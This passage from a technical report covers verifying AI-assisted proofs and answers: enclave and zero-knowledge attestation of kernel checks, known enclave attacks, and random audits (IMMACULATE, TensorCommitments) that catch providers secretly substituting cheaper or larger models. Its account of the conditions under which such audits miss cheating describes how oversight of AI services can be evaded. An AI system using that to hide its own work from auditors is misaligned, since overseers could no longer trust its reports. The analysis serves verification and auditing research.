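Ren emphasises the comparison of 120 against 114, with the same tools. But in that test EG-VAR received the correct formal statement, while the other setups had only the English question. One of the six questions that separated them asked "which time" had the lowest earthquake magnitude. The supplied statement specified that this meant the date, and the model without it gave a time of day. On most of the others, that model made an ordinary mistake, such as counting 40 people with a number above 1,500 when there were 14. A precise statement also helps prevent such mistakes, so we can't tell from the test how much of the gain came from the kernel.

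When the model had to write the statement itself, it got four statements wrong, the 3.3% error rate in Ren's summary. Another five answers used a different but defensible reading of the question, and Ren attributes two more mismatches to faults in the benchmark. The system gave no answer to the remaining eight. The complete system matched the reference answer less often than the same model with tools and no kernel, and it had 11 mismatches to that model's 6.

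In return, it offers a record that shows where an answer went wrong. One question asked for the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies. The model left "top five" out of the formal statement and averaged all of them, giving 241.6 instead of 276.06. The kernel accepted the proof because it was correct for the statement as written, but anybody who reads the statement can see the omission. In another case, the model wrote in its notes that it had restricted a question about mountains to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the formal statement contained no such restriction. Ren points out that a simple program could catch that kind of mismatch.

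The 1.7% error rate for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, is less reliable. Ren seems to have run Opus only on the nine questions where Sonnet had written a wrong statement or given up, and to have reused Sonnet's results for the other 111.

Ren also ran two sets of 20 questions on altered tables, again with correct formal statements supplied. One set had extreme changes, such as giving Egypt a population of 12. The other changed values by 10% to 25%, for example by making Mont Blanc slightly lower than Monte Rosa. EG-VAR followed the table every time. Sonnet with the same tools followed it on 16 of the 20 extreme cases and 18 of the 20 subtle ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, followed it on all 40 with tools, so the problem may be limited to models that have high confidence in memorized facts. Before the extreme test, Ren predicted that Sonnet would override the table in at least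 three of five subject areas, but it did so in only one. Ren designed the subtle set after the extreme test.

EG-VAR also got all 20 extreme cases right when Sonnet wrote the formal statements. This is better evidence for the design than the score of 120 out of 120, because nobody supplied the correct statement.

### Whether anyone can prove a claim about the world

James Fetzer's 1988 paper, the source of the grounding regress discussed earlier, is best known for its objection to proofs about real machines. Fetzer argued that a proof can establish what follows from a description of a computer, but only observation can tell us whether the physical computer fits that description. Likewise, no proof about a table can show that the Inquisition's clerks counted correctly.

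Defenders of formal methods mostly accept this and reply that a conditional guarantee, such as the one Dalrymple and colleagues want for AI systems, is still worth having. Ren answers a different complaint, that proof assistants are more than questions about data need. He thinks that language models have already made writing proofs practical, and that what takes the most effort is writing the rules for each source, which people can reuse for every later question.

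That reply addresses the cost but not Fetzer's point. A conditional guarantee is more useful when its conditions are easier to check than its conclusion. In the Córdoba example they are, because a historian who doubts the answer has only four table cells and a few rules to examine. For a household robot, the conditions would include a theory of floors, stairs and small children, and checking that theory could be as hard as judging the robot's safety directly. Ren's tests don't help with such cases because they use single tables, in which somebody has already recorded the relevant facts as numbers.

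### Four ways to vouch for a check

A reader who wants evidence that a kernel accepted a proof has four main options, none of which makes up for a bug in the kernel.

| Method | Measured cost | What else the reader must trust | Can the proof stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | 1.2 to 2.6 ms for three tiny theorems, minutes to hours for the Riemann proof | Only the reader's own computer | No |
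| Signed statement | Almost nothing | The operator and whoever holds the signing key | Yes |
| Hardware attestation | 2.2 times the price of an ordinary processor, in a test on AI models | The chip's vendor and the machine's physical security | Yes, unless someone breaks the hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 15 to 19 minutes to produce and 0.3 seconds to verify, for the same tiny theorems | The cryptography and the software that implements it | Yes |

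For most published mathematics, repeating the check is the obvious choice. A signed statement makes sense when readers already trust the operator, or when they want somebody to hold responsible if the claim is false. The other two methods are for readers who can't see the proof, or lack the resources to check it, and don't want to take the operator's word.

### Checking inside protected hardware

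Many modern processors can create a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read its memory or change what runs in it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to test AI models when the model's owner and the auditor don't trust each other. With a kernel in place of their test code and a proof certificate in place of the model, their procedure would work like this:

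1. The enclave starts from a published software image containing the kernel, and generates a fresh pair of encryption keys.
2. The hardware signs a hash of the image together with the enclave's public key.
3. The certificate's owner confirms that the hash matches the published image and that the signature is the vendor's, then encrypts the certificate so that only this enclave can read it.
4. The kernel checks the certificate, and the hardware signs a record containing the hashes of the statement and certificate and the verdict.
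5. The operator publishes the signed record in a log.

The hash of the statement stops the operator from attaching the record to a different theorem. Schnabl and colleagues note that a real system would also need protection against replayed messages, which they left out of their description.

Running a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in an Amazon enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores. Speed fell by only about 10%, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens a second. Most of the extra cost came from renting the larger machine that the enclave needed.

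Their summary gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but by their own prices that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave, and the ratio for the enclave is about 48. The difference matters for running AI models but hardly at all for proof checking, because the usual kernels run on ordinary processors anyway. Memory is more likely to be a problem. These enclaves have no permanent storage, so everything has to fit in memory, and con-leche needs about 50 GB for the Riemann proof.

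The signature can be trusted only if the hardware is secure. Schnabl and colleagues list three kinds of known attack. Side channels leak secrets through clues such as timing, and active attacks interfere with the enclave while it runs. In memory aliasing, which researchers described in 2025, an attacker gets around the isolation by making two addresses lead to the same piece of memory. In another attack, TEE.fail, which followed in October 2025, researchers used cheap equipment to watch the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an operator could produce a valid signature for a check that never ran.

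TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, which an operator with its own servers has. An operator that rents an enclave from a cloud company doesn't have this access, but readers then have to trust the cloud company. In the Amazon prototype, the company that owns the building also vouches for the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same job on several vendors' hardware so that readers can choose which signature to trust. However, breaking any one of the enclaves would then expose the proof.

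### Proving that a kernel accepted a hidden proof

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a program gave a certain output without revealing its input. Here the program is a kernel, the hidden input is a proof certificate, and the output is "accepted". A company could use one to show that it has a proof that its software is correct without revealing how the software works.

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh of Stanford did this for Lean in a system called zkPi, presented in 2024. The paper won the US National Security Agency's annual prize for the best cybersecurity paper, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*. zkPi handles only part of Lean's logic, leaving out, for example, quotient types, which the standard axiom `Quot.sound` governs. Its designers also had to convert the checker by hand into the arithmetic that zero-knowledge systems use. Luick, Kolesar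 and colleagues built a similar system for results from SMT solvers in *ZKSMT*.

*microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a student project at MIT, avoided the hand conversion by using a *zkVM*, a simulated computer that can produce a proof of what it ran. The students ran the existing checker nanoda inside a zkVM called SP1. The output identifies the checker and gives a hash of the input, a code for the theorem, the number of declarations and a cryptographic proof of about 4 KB. For security, the students fixed the checker's settings inside the program, presumably because someone who could edit them might permit an extra axiom. The input is not completely secret, because the number of declarations roughly indicates the proof's length and someone who guessed the exact input could confirm the guess from its hash.

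Their largest test theorem was that n + m = m + n for natural numbers:

| Method | Time to produce | Time to verify | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean check | None | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| zkVM proof, input not hidden | 2 minutes | 135 ms | 5.6 MB |
| zkVM proof, input hidden | 16 minutes | 276 ms | 4 KB |

For a theorem this small, verifying the zero-knowledge proof takes about a hundred times as long as checking the original. But the verification time hardly changed across the three theorems, because the last stage of the process has a fixed size. A reader would therefore save time once an ordinary check takes more than about 0.3 seconds.

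Producing the proof is a bigger problem. Even without hiding the input, the zkVM took between 10,000 and 46,000 times as long as an ordinary check. In November, nanoda took nearly 28 minutes to check the Riemann proof using 80 threads. If all the threads were busy, the students' computer would need very roughly 40 to 200 years at those ratios. The students found no obstacle to larger theorems apart from speed. Faster hardware or a network of machines would help, but for now the method suits short proofs that are worth keeping secret.

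A zero-knowledge proof also inherits every bug in the program it covers. Wang and colleagues recount a case in which Google used one to show that it knew a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption, without publishing the algorithm. Trail of Bits found bugs in the program that tested the hidden algorithm and used them to make a valid proof that it knew an even faster algorithm, although it had none. Similarly, a soundness bug in nanoda would let someone make a valid zero-knowledge proof that they had proved a theorem when they had not, and readers could not inspect the hidden proof to detect the error.

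The cryptographic software also belongs in the trusted base. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes one response, in which AI systems write Lean proofs about code from Plonky3, a cryptographic proof system.

An open-source project, *lean-tee*, offers zkVM receipts as a service. Despite its name (TEE stands for trusted execution environment), it doesn't use an enclave. Each receipt identifies the program that ran, its inputs and its output, and SP1 supplies the proof. The documentation recommends a real enclave for secrets because the software does not hide data from the machine running it. The project's standard programs apply published rules to votes, trades and compliance decisions. None is a proof checker, but users can write programs in Lean and run them in the zkVM.

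Because lean-tee has a demonstration mode with mock proofs, a reader must confirm which mode produced a receipt. The project also uses a modified copy of the runtime from Lean 4.32.1, which predates the fix for the string fault that led to the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone adapting lean-tee for a theorem ledger should check whether that copy contains the faulty function. The project describes checking a receipt as taking less computation than rerunning the program but gives no measurements, and the students' results suggest that this is false for small proofs.

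### When it matters which model ran

If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem is true whichever engine found the proof. But an abstention such as "engine A found nothing in ten hours" is informative only if engine A really ran. Success rates also depend on which engine ran, and customers who pay for an expensive model need to know that they got it. Model identity also matters wherever the kernel doesn't check a model's work, as when EG-VAR's model writes the formal statement. An operator can't claim the error rate measured for Sonnet if a cheaper model wrote the statements.

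*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes random audits of companies that sell access to language models. The company first publishes a hash of its model. For each answer, it stores the scores the model gave to possible next tokens and sends the customer a hash of them. An auditor poses as a customer, receives an answer and demands proof. The company must then run the published model on the same request at high precision, forcing it to choose the same tokens, and prove how far the new scores are from the stored ones.

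Graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so small differences in the scores are normal. When the researchers ran LLaMA3-70B honestly, the scores differed by more than their threshold on 0.017% of tokens. The figure rose to 1.7% when they used less precise arithmetic, and to 11% when they substituted the much smaller LLaMA3-8B.

An audit of a single request often misses cheating. The test caught between 42% and 99% of requests answered by a substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those that used arithmetic that takes less compute. Repeated audits make up for this. Suppose a company cheats on one request in ten and an audit of a cheating answer has a 1% chance of catching it. Each random audit then has a 0.1% chance of catching the company, and the chance that N audits all miss is 0.999^N. This falls to 5% after about 3,000 audits, which is very few for a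 service that handles millions of requests.

For an honest company, the extra record-keeping slows the service by 1% or less. Each audit takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but audits are rare. Guo and colleagues describe the method as needing no trusted hardware, yet their prototype produces its proofs inside an Intel enclave. They also estimate that the test wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000 honest answers. This figure is a statistical extrapolation, because they used only 1,500 test questions, too few to observe events that rare.

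The method assumes that a company cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and cannot recognise the auditor. Someone running a theorem ledger may instead want a new model to look brilliant, and could secretly use a larger one for a few famous problems. Guo and colleagues exclude cheating that raises the company's costs, and random audits of ordinary requests would probably miss those few runs anyway.

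To identify the engine behind a particular entry, somebody has to attest that run. The enclave procedure of Schnabl and colleagues can do this by signing a record that links a model's hash to a prompt and its answer. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% for enclaves on one of Nvidia's graphics processors.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computing. The company commits to the model's internal calculations, and the customer asks it to open selected parts. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the company's computing time, and the customer's checks took 0.12% as long as the run. Checking the commitments shows that nobody changed the committed numbers afterwards, but Baser and colleagues warn that this alone doesn't establish where the data came from. The evidence that the named model produced the numbers is statistical and depends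 on which parts the customer asks to see.

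## Replacing the engine and upgrading the kernel

When an operator changes the engine, the statements in the ledger stay the same, the accepted certificates still pass the kernel, and past entries remain true records of what earlier engines did, so nobody has to re-check anything. The new engine may settle more or fewer new statements, use more or less compute, produce longer or shorter proofs, and abstain on different statements. Users also change what they ask. If they respond to a stronger engine by submitting harder statements, its success rate can fall below the old engine's.

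The yearly competition for SMT solvers indicates how much engines differ. SMT-COMP's *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025) lists results on 1,040 problems about fixed-length binary numbers, with a limit of 20 minutes each. cvc5 solved 952, YicesQS 886 and Bitwuzla 839, all without a recorded error. cvc5 was also the slowest of the three, at about 35 seconds of processor time per solved problem, compared with 20 for YicesQS and 11 for Bitwuzla. YicesQS found 230 problems satisfiable and cvc5 found 225, so YicesQS must have solved at least five that cvc5 missed.

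### Comparing two engines on the same statements

A replacement test can follow five steps:

1. Freeze a set of statements, along with the library, the kernel version and the budget for each run. Include some statements with no published results, because a new language model may have learned from the old engine's published proofs.
2. Run both engines on the whole set and send every certificate to the same kernel.
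3. Sort the statements by the two engines' outcomes.
4. Investigate every statement that one engine proved and the other refuted, and don't switch until each conflict has an explanation.
5. Send new statements to the new engine, but keep a working copy of the old one.

Suppose the set has 1,000 statements. Engine A proves 620, refutes 80 and abstains on 300. Engine B proves 700, refutes 90 and abstains on 210, including 15 that A proved. B also repeats all of A's refutations, and there are no conflicts. These figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

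| | B proved | B refuted | B abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proved | 605 | 0 | 15 | 620 |
| A refuted | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| A abstained | 95 | 10 | 195 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 90 | 210 | 1,000 |

B proved 95 statements that A had not and failed to prove 15 that A had, a net gain of 80 proofs. The ledger keeps A's 620 proofs and adds B's 95 new ones, so it holds 715 proofs, 90 refutations and 195 open statements. An operator who overwrote A's outcomes with B's would lose 15 valid theorems.

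The 15 losses, 2.4% of A's proofs, may be ordinary variation between runs. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their search with the same program, they lost 1.9% of their proofs. The operator can measure this variation by running A again. If A also fails to repeat about 15 of its proofs, the losses do not show a particular weakness in B.

If the losses are real, A could still be useful as a backup. On another 1,000 statements like these, B would settle about 790, and running A on the other 210 would settle about 15 more. That is about 14 runs of A for each extra proof, which is probably worthwhile if A takes little compute.

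B's 105 new results should go through a second checker, because an engine that had become better at finding kernel bugs would also appear to prove more.

Passing a small test is weak evidence that an engine is reliable. The open-source tool reasonsmith, which checks automated decisions against regulations, lets users plug in their own engines and tests each one on eight cases with known answers. An engine that gets 5% of such cases wrong would pass all eight about two times in three (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). The tool's core re-checks any counterexample an engine supplies, and it labels results to show whether they were checked or rest on trust in the engine. But the plug-ins run in the same process as the core, so the user also has to trust the plug-ins' code.

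### When one engine proves what the other refutes

Suppose B had refuted S, one of A's 620 theorems. The ledger counts a refutation as an accepted proof of the negation, so the kernel would have accepted proofs of both S and not-S, which together prove False. A sound kernel with consistent axioms never accepts both, whatever the engines submit. The fault would therefore have to be in the kernel, the axioms or the record.

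An investigator can find out which by joining the two certificates into a single proof of False and giving it to the kernel version named in the entries. If the kernel rejects the proof, the record is probably wrong. Perhaps one certificate never passed, or somebody changed a definition between the two runs and the entries concern different statements. If the kernel accepts the proof, the investigator next checks which axioms it uses and would first suspect any extra axiom, such as one that `native_decide` added. If the proof uses only the standard axioms, the most likely cause is a kernel bug, and an independent checker that rejects the proof will show which step to examine.

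Knowing which engine produced the bad certificate still helps, because its other proofs may use the same trick. But removing that engine would not repair the kernel.

Solvers that return answers without evidence give no such assurance. If one such solver returns `sat` and another returns `unsat` for the same formula, one of them may be wrong.

### Amazon's solvers and unstable proofs

Amazon's Zelkova, which analyses rules about who may access customers' data, sends each question to several solvers and uses the first result. This makes it easy to introduce a new solver, because the old ones can keep running beside it. However, any system that accepts the first answer without a certificate relies on every solver in the group being correct.

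According to *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, cvc5 handles about a billion calls a day across Amazon's access-policy tools, Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks and Kiro, a programming environment. At that volume, an upgrade that turned one answer in 10,000 into `unknown` would affect 100,000 calls a day.

Upgrades can do this because of *proof instability*, in which a change that should make no difference, such as renaming a variable, makes a solver much slower or causes it to fail. *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*, a 2025 proposal by Shah, Zhou (who works at Amazon Web Services) and colleagues, says that Amazon has called instability a serious challenge. Amazon staff also gave talks on the problem at POPL in January 2024, covering how to make proofs in Dafny more stable and how to use several solvers for it (*Proof Stability / Brittleness /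 Scale*, 2024). Dafny is a programming language whose users state what their code should do and have an SMT solver check it.

The most detailed measurements of upgrades come from *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023), which tested 17,043 solver queries from six verified software projects. It made 60 equivalent copies of each query by each of three methods: reordering the assumptions, renaming the symbols and changing the solver's random seed. The solver had one minute per copy. Roughly, a query counted as stable if at least 95% of its copies succeeded, unsolvable if fewer than 5% did, and unstable in between. With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable overall, and 5.0% in the worst project.

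Newer versions of Z3 made three of the six projects notably less stable. Between versions 4.8.5 and 4.8.8, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Two small changes, out of 1,453 made in that period, accounted for 192 of them. Both altered how Z3 orders the alternatives in an "or" statement, which doesn't affect the formula's meaning. Z3's developers have since merged a fix. F*, another verification language, was still using the four-year-old version 4.8.5 when the study came out.

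Raising the solver's time limit from 60 to 150 seconds left the share of unstable queries roughly the same in the two projects tested. Shah and colleagues partly explain this by noting that on most failed copies, the solver either uses up the whole time limit or stops early without an answer. They think a solver that stops early has applied too few of the general facts it was given, while one that runs out of time has applied too many. A ledger should therefore record the two kinds of failure separately, since a longer limit is unlikely to help a solver that stops early.

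More recent figures are mixed. Shah and colleagues report that about 1% of queries are unstable in projects written with Verus, a newer tool for Rust programs. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) found that instability rose slightly in most Verus projects when the solver received more background facts, though in one project this made only one query in 363 unstable.

Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran 60,000 reordered queries through Z3 and cvc5. Z3 was unstable on 29% of the hard queries from one type of program checker and on 8% of a random sample from the same source. On queries from another type of tool, the figures were 1% and 0%. They counted a query as hard if at least one solver had timed out on it, so the 29% is weak evidence about everyday work. Their definition of "unstable" also differs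 from Mariposa's. Running times varied more, even in proportion to their average, on queries that took longer. An upgrade is therefore most likely to lose the theorems that an engine can barely prove.

An operator with a trusted kernel can use this variation to find extra proofs. If half the reorderings of a statement succeed, trying five random ones gives a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5^5). The extra attempts take computing time, but the kernel still checks any proof they produce.

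### How Sledgehammer avoids depending on its solvers

The projects in Mariposa keep their source code and call the solver again to verify it, so an upgrade puts every proof at risk. Isabelle's Sledgehammer works differently. When a user asks it to prove a goal, it picks facts from the library that look relevant, translates them, and sends the problem to several outside provers, which can include E, Vampire, cvc5 and Z3. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer looks at which facts the prover used. Isabelle then tries to rebuild the proof from that short list with its own methods, and every step goes through its kernel. What the user keeps may be a single line:

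```isabelle
by (metis add.commute mult.assoc)
```

`metis` is a small prover inside Isabelle, and the two names refer to library facts. Anyone can replay this line without the outside prover that suggested it, so replacing that prover can't break the proof. If Isabelle can't rebuild a proof, the outside prover's result doesn't count as a theorem.

Some suggestions use the `smt` method instead of `metis`. This method normally calls an SMT solver again on each replay, so a solver upgrade can still make the line fail, although it can't make Isabelle accept a step that its kernel rejects. Even the `metis` line is a script rather than an exported proof, so it stops working if the library renames `add.commute`.

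### Depending on a language and its library

Replacing an engine is easiest when the new one accepts the same input language, but shared standards don't guarantee this. Zhou and colleagues had planned to test cvc5 as well as Z3. At first cvc5 couldn't parse any of the queries from Dafny or F*, because those tools use syntax and features specific to Z3. After the researchers converted the queries, cvc5 solved only about 14% of those in one Dafny project, and advice from cvc5's developers didn't help much. Years of adjusting proofs until Z3 accepted them had made the project dependent on Z3, though nobody had decided that it should be.

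A proof language can tie an operator down in the same way. An operator who stores statements in Lean can use any engine that writes Lean, but moving to Isabelle would require translating the statements and having people confirm that the translations mean the same thing. Leaving Lean's Mathlib library is even harder, because its definitions depend on one another. A theorem that mentions the zeta function, for example, uses Mathlib's definition, which rests on many others.

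A new version of Lean can also break old proofs. According to its release notes, version 4.33.0 changed a default that controls how far Lean unfolds definitions when it compares types. A tactic such as `simp`, which simplifies a goal using known lemmas, may no longer apply a lemma that it used before. An old proof script can then fail although the theorem and the mathematics are unchanged. Users can restore the old behaviour with a setting while they repair their scripts. A language model that learned from older Lean code may keep writing proofs that rely on the old default, so upgrading Lean can make an unchanged engine abstain more often.

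An upgrade can also make a statement provable. Before this release, Lean's floating-point type had no logical definition, so compiled programs could calculate with these numbers but the kernel could not check the results. Version 4.33.0 added a definition, and the kernel can now confirm by calculation that floating-point rounding makes 0.1 + 0.2 differ from 0.3. An engine that abstained on this claim in July might prove it in August. The statement's hash would rightly change too, because it covers the type's definition, so the operator needs to link the two entries to show readers that the older question has been settled.

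Exports reduce this dependence for accepted proofs because they contain the definitions they use and don't rely on tactics, but they still need a checker that can read their format. In November, the copy of lean4lean in a newer Lean release could not read the core library behind the Riemann proof.

### What it costs to admit more kinds of engine

*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) describes LARA, a language for research papers that accepts several proof formats at once. Authors declare their claims, evidence and known objections, and a program works out which claims still stand. Objections can defeat most inferences, but a strictly deductive step needs a certificate from a registered checker, unless the rules explicitly mark that kind of step as trusted.

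The registry has four checkers. One handles basic logic, another exact fractions, and a third compares decimal numbers, for example to confirm that 0.74 is greater than 0.71. The fourth looks up whether an item appears in a list that somebody has declared complete. A checker has to satisfy four conditions to join:

- It always finishes, and it gives the same verdict on the same input.
- Its translation gives two propositions the same formula only if LARA treats them as identical.
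- If it accepts a certificate, the conclusion follows from the premises in its own logic.
- It reports every premise that the proof relied on, although it may also list some that the proof didn't need.

He and Liu proved in Lean that swapping one registered checker for another leaves the status of every claim unchanged, provided both accept exactly the same steps. In this report's terms, the theorem is about replacing a kernel, since an engine in LARA is whatever writes the certificates. But operators usually want a new checker because it accepts steps the old one couldn't handle, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

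The appendix lists nine trusted components: the code that reads the input, the test for whether two propositions are identical, the checks on evidence and arguments, the policy validator, the checks on objections, the checker registry, the compiler, the program that computes the statuses, and the error reports. The registry counts as one component however many checkers it contains, so a fifth checker would leave the total at nine. But it would add code that could certify a false step if it contained a mistake, and a translation into that checker's logic that somebody has to examine separately.

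This is still better than putting every kind of reasoning into one large kernel, because LARA records which checkers each result depends on. A bug in the fraction checker can affect only the results that used it. An untrusted translator, the alternative from the first section, would make even the fifth checker unnecessary.

Several checkers seem necessary, though the evidence is limited. In one study, a language model classified a sample of 60 research claims by the kind of checker they needed. It assigned 35 to a specialised checker, mostly to redo arithmetic from published tables, and one to the basic logic checker. Only one registered checker accepted a certificate in that study.

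### Upgrading the kernel

Every verdict in the ledger depends on a kernel, so a kernel upgrade needs its own test. The operator can run the old and new kernels on the same full set of certificates. The set should also include invalid proofs like those in the Lean Kernel Arena, because a kernel that has become too permissive will still accept every valid one.

The new version can reject an old certificate for a reason that casts no doubt on the theorem. Since version 4.33.0, Lean's kernel has rejected names that contain `_nested`, because they could clash with names the kernel generates and let it accept a false proof. A valid proof that happened to use such a name would now fail until someone renamed the item.

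A soundness bug, such as the one behind July's Collatz "disproof", makes the work more urgent. Three facts about an entry help the operator decide how soon to re-check it:

- **Which checkers accepted the proof, and in which versions.** If one of them didn't have the fault, the entry is less urgent. It isn't completely safe, since the Collatz proof used a different fault in each of two checkers.
- **How the check ran.** A bug that needs hostile code in the kernel's own process can't have affected a check of an export in a separate one.
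- **Which features the proof uses.** The Collatz bug involved nested inductive types, so a proof can't exploit it if there are none in its export.

These facts are more useful for deciding the order than for deciding what to skip, because developers may not know at first how much a bug affects.

To re-check an entry, the operator needs the export, including every definition and lemma behind the theorem, the approved axioms, and the checker's settings, which can change a verdict. For example, a setting now fixes the depth at which Lean's kernel gives up. Before version 4.33.0, that depth depended on the computer's memory stack, so a deeply nested proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. If the operator stored only a script, somebody has to rebuild the proof with the old version of Lean, export it and give the export to the repaired kernel. If the ledger has only a hash and a verdict,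 an engine has to find a proof again.

The result goes into a new entry that points to the old one:

| What happens on re-checking | New label | Current status of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired kernel accepts the proof | Confirmed | Proved |
| It rejects a step that used the bug | Withdrawn | Open |
| It rejects the proof for another reason | Held | Open until someone explains the rejection |
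| It declines or runs out of resources | Not re-checked | Proved by the old kernel only |
| Nobody has the certificate | Unsupported | Open |

A withdrawn theorem is open, not refuted, so the current engine should try it again. Any later theorem that relied on it must also lose its "proved" status. If each export includes every proof it depends on, the repaired kernel will reject those later proofs too. If proofs only cite other ledger entries, the operator needs a list of which entries depend on which.

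### What a re-check might cost

The following figures are invented to show the proportions. Suppose 40,000 accepted entries depend on the faulty kernel, each export is 2 MB, and a check takes 30 seconds on one processor core. The operator runs two checkers on every export and pays $0.05 per core-hour.

- Storage: 40,000 × 2 MB = 80 GB
- Computing time: 40,000 × 2 × 30 seconds ≈ 667 core-hours, or about ten and a half hours on 64 cores
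- Price: 667 × $0.05 ≈ $33

At that price there is no reason to skip any entry. Even a very large proof would add little, since nanoda's check of the Riemann proof would cost under $2 at the same rate per thread. Staff time would cost more. If 20 proofs fail and each takes half a day to diagnose, a specialist would need ten working days.

Now suppose the operator kept only the hashes, and finding a proof again costs $2 in engine time. Repeating all 40,000 searches would cost $80,000. The new engine might also fail to find some of the old proofs. If it missed the same share as engine B in the earlier example, 15 in 620, about 970 theorems would become open again, even if every one of them is true.
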